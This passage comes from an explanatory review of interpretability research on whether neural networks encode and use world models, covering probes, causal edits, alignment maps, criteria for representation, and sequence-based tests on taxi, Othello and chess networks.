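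The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, after every layer and at every mention of a fruit in the final walk. They retrained the probes and repeated the erasure for 20 rounds, because one round left much of the map readable. As a control, they edited random directions, matching the size and number of dimensions of the erasure. The table shows how much each edit reduced the log probability of the correct answer for the smallest model on the 4 × 4 grid. A reduction of 0.106 means the probability fell by about 10 per cent.

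| Edit | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random edit of the same size | 0.221 | 0.052 |
| Difference | −0.104 | +0.054 |

The difference increased in all 15 combinations of model and map, and significantly so (in the statistical sense) in 12. The researchers interpret this as greater, though still partial, use of the map.

However, the increase came mostly from the control: with demonstrations, random edits did less damage in all 15 combinations. Erasing the map did more damage in only eight, and this extra damage accounted for more than half of the increase in just one. Demonstrations may therefore have made the models more robust to random edits as well as more reliant on the map. The results with 16 demonstrations are easier to interpret on their own, and they show that erasing the map did more damage than the random edit in nine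 of the 15 combinations.

Some of the improvement in accuracy also came from elimination, the shortcut of guessing among the unused words. Shuffling the final walk destroyed the information about the map, yet the Qwen3 models remained almost as accurate. The closed models lost clearly more accuracy, so their success depended more on the map. Elimination does not fully explain even the open models' accuracy, because those that narrowed the answer to three fruits then chose correctly more than a third of the time.

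Both studies find that, without demonstrations, models encode a readable map but perform poorly on tasks that require it. They differ over whether demonstrations help. Lepori and colleagues still found poor performance after giving three worked problems on a 5 × 5 grid, but they kept every word in the same place throughout. Demonstrations did help in the later study, which used up to 32 of them and changed the places each time. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

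### Edits that create an effect

Without demonstrations, the random edits in that study did more damage than erasing the map in 14 of the 15 combinations. This is possibly because hidden states normally vary little along a random direction, so an edit scaled up to match the real one can push them far outside their usual range, while erasing the map moves them towards an average. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues (2026), who show that interventions can push hidden states outside the range a network normally produces and activate hidden pathways.

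Makelov and colleagues show how such a pathway can make a direction look like the model's record of a fact. The entry *x* from earlier encodes the key's location, but later layers don't use it. Suppose another entry, *y*, is zero in every text about the key. Later layers use *y*, and a positive value would make the model answer "Box A". Makelov and colleagues call *y* a dormant direction. The table shows what happens when researchers swap the key's location from a text with the key in Box A into one with the key in Box B.

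| Hidden state | *x* | *y* | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text, key in Box A | 1 | 0 | None |
| Base text, key in Box B | −1 | 0 | None |
| Base text after swapping both entries | 1 | 0 | None |
| Base text after swapping along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Towards "Box A" |

The two texts' values along (1, 1)/√2 differ by √2, so the last edit adds (1, 1) to the base state. The model then answers as if the key were in Box A, although it never used *x*, and *y* was always zero before the edit. Swapping both entries between the texts has no effect, which exposes the problem.

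Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in real language models, both in a task of completing a sentence with the right name and in factual recall. They expect it to be common in the long inner vectors of MLPs and less common in the hidden states that pass between layers. They do not reject edits of this kind altogether, because they also found a direction for the names task that passed further tests.

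Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 gives *y* = −1, which pushes the answer the opposite way, so one could also say that two directions both carry the key's location but normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain perfectly balanced pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a published reply.

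Under either description, it is useful to compare the effect of swapping a part with the effect of swapping the whole hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as in the example, where 1 + (−1) = 0.

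Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output, often finds directions with larger effects than swapping the whole hidden state. For movie reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire final hidden state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of swapping the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not by itself better evidence that the model uses the state it encodes.

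Researchers can guard against these problems by choosing the direction before they measure its effect and reporting the effect of the whole-state swap as well. They can also set the size of an addition from the natural difference between texts with the key in Box A and texts with it in Box B, then check that the edited values occur in real texts, which would rule out *y* = 1. A whole-state swap at least inserts a hidden state the model produced, though its combination with the surrounding text may be new, as in the Alchemy edit that left two beakers empty.

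### Maps that can fit any network

To show that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as updating the key's location after each sentence, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They translate a hidden state into variables, change one variable, and translate the result back. Then they check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

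Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Intuitively, such a map can work like a lookup table. For each hidden state, it determines what the algorithm would do and returns another hidden state that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network. In experiments, nonlinear maps produced the predicted output over 80 per cent of the time in networks with random weights.

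Restricting the map to simple functions, such as linear ones, largely avoids this problem, but as with probes, it can miss states that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because causal tests alone cannot determine which maps to allow. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network, which suggests that the map has partly learned the task.

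A study should therefore justify its choice of map. As with a probe, it should also test the map on new texts and compare the result with that from an untrained network.

### When does an encoded state count as a representation?

Philosophers ask the related question of what makes an internal state a representation. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for language models, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise as follows.

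| Criterion | Requirement | Test for the key's location |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe beats the baselines on new texts |
| Use | The model uses that information to perform its task | Editing the location changes the answer as predicted |
| Misrepresentation | The activations could be wrong about the property | In some texts, the encoded location is wrong and leads to a wrong answer |

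The last criterion separates representations from mere signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense cannot be false, so a theory of representation needs something more to account for error.

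Researchers can also test whether a wrong answer comes from a misrepresented state. For example, the key may be in Box B when the model answers "Box A". If the probe also decodes "Box A", and changing the encoded location to Box B corrects the answer, the encoded state explains the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the probe still decodes "Box B", it may have found a location that the model encodes but does not use for this answer.

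*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain behaviour. It also argues that defining representation relative to a task makes claims about representation less general. Lepori and colleagues found that models could continue a walk when it was part of their own response, but struggled to apply a new rule to the same map. If the map guided the continuation, Harding's account would let one say that a model represented the map for continuing the walk but not for applying the rule. That fits the evidence better than a single verdict on whether the model represents the map, but it gives little guidance about whether the model would represent it for a third task.

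Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for a more specific kind of representation, one of what the model treats as true. The conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and each is a matter of degree.

A representation is accurate if it is mostly right where one would expect the model to know the answer. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

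Coherence requires a probe's labels for related statements to be logically consistent. If it labels "the key is in Box B" true, it should label "the key is not in Box B" false. Many properties besides truth meet this condition, including being believed by most people in some group, so coherence is not enough either.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this partly on practical grounds, because a probe that works only where researchers already know the answers is of little use. The hidden maps of fruits raise a similar problem across prompts. In the last layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe directions found with no demonstrations overlapped with those found with 16 by an average of only 0.19, where 1 means the same directions. The overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations was 0.88. A method that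 could predict this shift would restore some uniformity.

Use is the hardest of the four to test for beliefs in general. True beliefs can help a model either inform its users or deceive them, and the text would differ, so researchers who change an encoded belief cannot always say what the model should write next. But a question about the key's location has one correct answer for each encoded state, so researchers can write down the predicted answer before making the edit.

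## Does an encoded state amount to a coherent world model?

A model can encode the key's location and use it to answer questions, yet still lack consistent rules for how locations change. Suppose that the key and the coin start in Box A, and compare two continuations:

> Move the key to Box B. Move the coin to Box C.

> Move the coin to Box C. Move the key to Box B.

If two texts lead to the same world state, the same events can follow both, and the same questions have the same answers. A model that responds differently to later events in the two texts has a flawed world model, even if a probe finds the right locations in both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests based on this idea that do not need a probe.

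### Worlds as finite automata

The tests apply to worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has finite sets of states and tokens, and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. In the box example, each instruction could be a token, and "Take the key out of Box A" would be invalid whenever the key was elsewhere.

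A model recovers such a world if, after every valid sequence, it can generate exactly the continuations the automaton allows. Since real networks give every token some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if its probability exceeds a threshold, usually 1 per cent.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model recovers the world if and only if it accepts exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence. A model can still be almost perfect on the common check of whether its next move is legal without encoding anything about the state, even though the proof seems to justify that check.

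"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is valid unless its column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of states. In all of those states, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will make a valid move.

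The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that for any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of tokens is valid from one and invalid from the other. That sequence may be long, so this check, which compares only single next tokens, can fail to separate the states.

### Compression and distinction

A version with two columns and three rows is small enough to work through. Here (2, 0) means two discs in the first column and none in the second.

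| Moves so far | State | Valid next moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (1, 1) | 1 or 2 |
| 2, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 or 2 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 1 or 2 |

The compression test compares two sequences that reach the same state, such as the first two rows. A model fails if it accepts the continuation "1, 1" after one sequence and rejects it after the other.

The distinction test compares sequences that reach different states, such as those in the first and third rows. Both states allow the same next moves, but the continuation "1, 1" is valid from (1, 1) and overfills the first column from (2, 0). Six continuations separate the states this way, staying valid from (1, 1) but becoming invalid from (2, 0) only at the last move: 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211. Recall is the share of these six that the model accepts after "1, 2" and rejects after "1, 1", so a model that does this for three has a recall of 0.5.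 Precision is the share of the model's own separating sequences that actually separate the states.

A model that gives every column the same probability gets a perfect score on the compression test, because it accepts any continuation after any sequence, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A study therefore needs both tests.

Real networks allow too many continuations to check them all. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one sequence in a pair and checked whether every token in them also passed the threshold after the other sequence. The test is strict, because a single rejected token made the pair fail.

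### Taxi rides in Manhattan

They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. One transformer trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
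|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and none of the networks was perfect. The first network also found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs. All three seemed to have learned the map by the usual tests, including a linear probe for the current intersection.

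The compression scores depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 10 per cent to one in a million raised the random-walk network's score from 0.16 to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11. At one in 10,000, the network scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. It did not recover the world exactly at any threshold, but a compression score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the map was missing.

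Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, with an algorithm that used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Correct routes with turns mislabelled at random, at the network's error rate, produced a map much closer to the real one.

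The two networks trained on shortest paths often failed to complete routes when forced to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it had scored as least likely. These networks completed 66 and 64 per cent of routes when 1 per cent of turns were replaced, but only 6 and 4 per cent when 10 per cent were replaced. The random-walk network was much more robust. When the replacement turns were random, it completed 97 per cent of routes with half the turns replaced and 74 per cent with three quarters replaced.

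### A good map and a lost driver

These results show that probe accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour, but they don't show where the errors arise. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internals and concluded that its map was faithful, but that the network sometimes failed to track its position on it.

Averaging the hidden states of routes through each intersection and subtracting the overall average gave one direction per intersection. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A further test of whether the network used the encoded position involved editing it from one intersection to another, where both were one move from the destination but required different moves. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93.0 per cent of 200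 cases, compared with 8.0 per cent when the edits used the directions of random intersections. Edits using a linear probe's directions worked at most 59.0 per cent of the time, although the probe read the position with 98.1 per cent accuracy.

The network also encoded the streets. When the researchers inserted the direction for an intersection and gave the network a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6 per cent of streets.

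Thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden state, so their directions overlap. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long route and far from the destination, and the direction for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal where the taxi is. Training routes rarely include this situation, but the routes used to draw the map often do. These errors aren't random, which may be why randomly mislabelled turns produced a better map.

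Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the noise in the position signal just before illegal moves. This cut the probability assigned to illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent across four types of failure. They thus showed that faults in the decoded state caused many of the errors.

In all 146 pairs of routes inspected, including the 94 that failed the compression test, both routes decoded to the same correct intersection. The failures usually arose later, when the network lost its position during the continuation. For the same pairs of routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 when the destination was 1–4 moves away to 0.167 when it was 61–99 moves away.

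Strengthening the correct position signal after every move helped on all three tests:

| Test | Original network | With position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed with three quarters of turns replaced by unlikely ones | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The gains support the explanation, but with a compression score of 0.691, many failures remain unexplained. Strengthening the signal at a single layer may not have been enough, or the network may have other faults.

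Teoh and colleagues had a related concern about the benchmark. They trained their own networks for six passes through the data because performance had generally not settled after one. They tested only destinations within 50 moves, so that failures would more likely reflect the map than the difficulty of planning long routes.

The defence does not apply to the network trained on shortest paths. The directions that Beckmann and colleagues found in it identified the current intersection only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the original linear probe. The two studies read the position in different ways, so it may be decodable without being encoded as one clear direction per intersection. A probe for the next intersection was right only 23.5 per cent of the time. The original conclusion that this network's map is incoherent still looks reasonable.

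### Two Othello networks and a seating puzzle

The same tests found differences between two Othello networks that had similar results for legal moves and board probes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one on random games and the other on championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
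| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

This is good evidence that the random-game network follows the board consistently. The championship network's zero is harder to interpret. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts their play gives many legal moves a very low probability. Two openings that lead to the same board may also suggest different playing styles, so a good predictor could reasonably expect different moves after each. But style cannot explain why the network played illegal moves after detours.

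Vafa and colleagues tested language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The state was the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it usually accepted some further statement after one description of a state and rejected the same statement after an equivalent description. The models are old, and because the researchers did not probe them, the result does not establish whether the fault lay in the encoded state or in how the models reasoned from it.

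### Learning a new task from a few examples

In a different kind of test, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained networks further on small sets of examples and examined how the networks generalised. Learning algorithms have to favour some generalisations over others, a preference called inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour generalisations that depend on the world state.

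The random-label test described earlier measured whether networks give the same label to different sequences that reach the same Othello board (respecting the state) and how well they distinguish different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for respecting the state and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. An identical network without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843.

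These scores suggest that pretraining gave the transformer no preference for the board, but it must have made information about the board easier to use. When the researchers trained both networks to report which colour had more discs, the pretrained one reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other 75.4 per cent. A network with a good board representation might also score low on distinguishing states, because it could generalise from one board to similar ones. The score for respecting the state is stronger evidence against such a representation, because a rule that depended only on the board would give identical boards identical labels.

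In the study's physics example, a transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but the search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

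Predicting an orbit does not require a concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton published his law of gravitation. The network could therefore describe motion well without using a general law. A probe might recover a planet's distance from the sun from such a network without showing which law, if any, the network applied. Vafa and colleagues did not edit an encoded state, so their results do not show that a faulty state caused the poor force predictions.

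This method has a clear advantage over a probe because it uses only whether two inputs share a state. The choice between the labels "black" and "mine", which mattered so much for Othello probes, therefore makes no difference. Researchers still have to decide which situations count as the same state.

### A board made of many small rules

Even a network that tracks the state well may do so untidily. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes 2024 work in which student researchers examined how Othello-GPT computes the board. They found many rules that each applied to a small area. One neuron's activity matched this rule: if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule gives the wrong result if D4 is empty. Other rules can correct such errors, and together the rules nearly always produce the right board.

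Mitchell contrasts this collection with an orrery and compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She doubts that the collection would adapt to a 10 × 10 board. The students' best guess was that the network uses no single compact algorithm, but they had not ruled one out.

A patchwork of many small rules that operate in parallel may also suit the network's design. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network can't update the board one move per layer.

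The earlier results from probes and edits still hold after this finding, whichever rules produce the board. But high average accuracy does not show that the rules work in every position, because ordinary test games may contain few of the positions where they fail.

### Searching for the positions that break a model

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for chess positions in which a model makes an illegal move. They trained 24 transformers on random or skilled games and played legal moves against each one. A model is sound if it never responds with an illegal move. None of the 24 was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games.

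The table shows how often a network trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move. The opponent, White, chose its moves by one of five rules.

| White's choice among legal moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The move the network considers most likely | 17.2% |
| The move the network considers least likely | 51.6% |
| The move that causes the largest error in the probed board | 54.1% |
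| A random move | 67.3% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

These figures are for whole games, so they are higher than error rates for single moves. Some networks also failed abruptly once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Those failures may be due more to the game's length than to the position.

Familiar openings can make a network trained on skilled games seem safer from attack than it is. For one trained on 16 million human games, the strongest attack succeeded in about 38 per cent of games that began with moves from the training data, but in 86 per cent of games that began with 30 random legal moves by each player. Openings from the training data tended to keep the game in positions similar to those the network had trained on.

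The attack on the probed board can be used to test whether errors in that board cause the illegal moves. If they did, most of the illegal moves should be legal on the probed board. For networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19 per cent were, and the rest were illegal on the probed board as well.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays little or no causal part in most of these networks' predictions. Their evidence is strongest for the final layer, whose hidden states they probed. They did not edit an encoded board, and an earlier layer could have used one to choose the move. That would be consistent with earlier results from Othello networks, where edits worked in the middle layers but lost their effect near the end.

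### Is a world model a matter of internals or behaviour?

Sequence tests measure only what a network outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that saying a network has a world model is a claim about what happens inside it. Their lookup table for tic-tac-toe would pass every compression and distinction test without containing a model of the game in their sense. They add that many disputes about world models are really about how a system works, especially whether its success will carry over to new situations.

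A lookup table is feasible for tic-tac-toe because the board can be filled in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. No table could hold every sequence of Othello moves or every story about boxes, so a model that passes a broad set of new tests in a larger world is probably not relying on pure lookup. Passing does not show what representation the model uses instead. Conversely, the taxi network had an accurate map and used it, but still failed the compression test about half the time.

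Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires the readout from the hidden state to be simple, but doesn't require the computation that produced the hidden state to be simple. A network that assembles an Othello board from hundreds of small rules can therefore contain a world model. They suggest that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

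The taxi network's tracking is close to what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a local world model, because it works well on familiar routes but gets worse on long ones.

For the stronger sense of "world model", which includes predicting changes, the range of situations the rules cover matters more than their form. Small rules that give correct updates throughout a stated range are enough for predictions within it. Mitchell would ask for more, including abstraction and ease of use, though she thinks people probably also combine abstract models with heuristics. Reporting where the updates are correct is more informative than arguing over whether an imperfect set of rules counts as a world model.

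### Adding sequence tests to a probing study

Researchers can combine both kinds of evidence by writing pairs of texts that reach the same state in different ways. The two orders of moving the key and the coin are one such pair. A harder pair would send the key through several boxes in one text and move it directly in the other, with irrelevant sentences added to make the lengths equal. The two texts in a pair should yield the same decoded state and, after the same further events, the same answers.

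| Decoded states | Later answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Both correct | The model tracks the state consistently in these texts |
| Both correct | One wrong | The model does not use the decoded state, or loses track during later events |
| One wrong | Both correct | The probe failed, or the model answers from other information |
| One wrong | The matching answer wrong | The encoded state may have caused the error |

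Researchers can confirm the last explanation by correcting the encoded state, as in the test for misrepresentation. To check the second explanation, they would probe again after each later event, as the taxi study did, and find where the model goes wrong.

In tests that use ordinary language, the continuations compared should be questions about the state. Two texts can describe the same situation in different styles, and a model should then predict different next words. Comparing all possible continuations would penalise the model for adjusting its predictions to the style.

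A study also needs pairs of texts that lead to different states but have the same answers at first. Suppose the coin is in Box C in both texts, while the key is in Box A in one and Box B in the other. The answer to "Where is the coin?" is the same for both. After "Move the contents of Box A to Box D", the key should be in Box D in the first text and still in Box B in the second. Researchers can search for the follow-up events that cause the most errors, as Balogh and Jelasity did with chess moves. They can also include texts longer than those the model usually handles.
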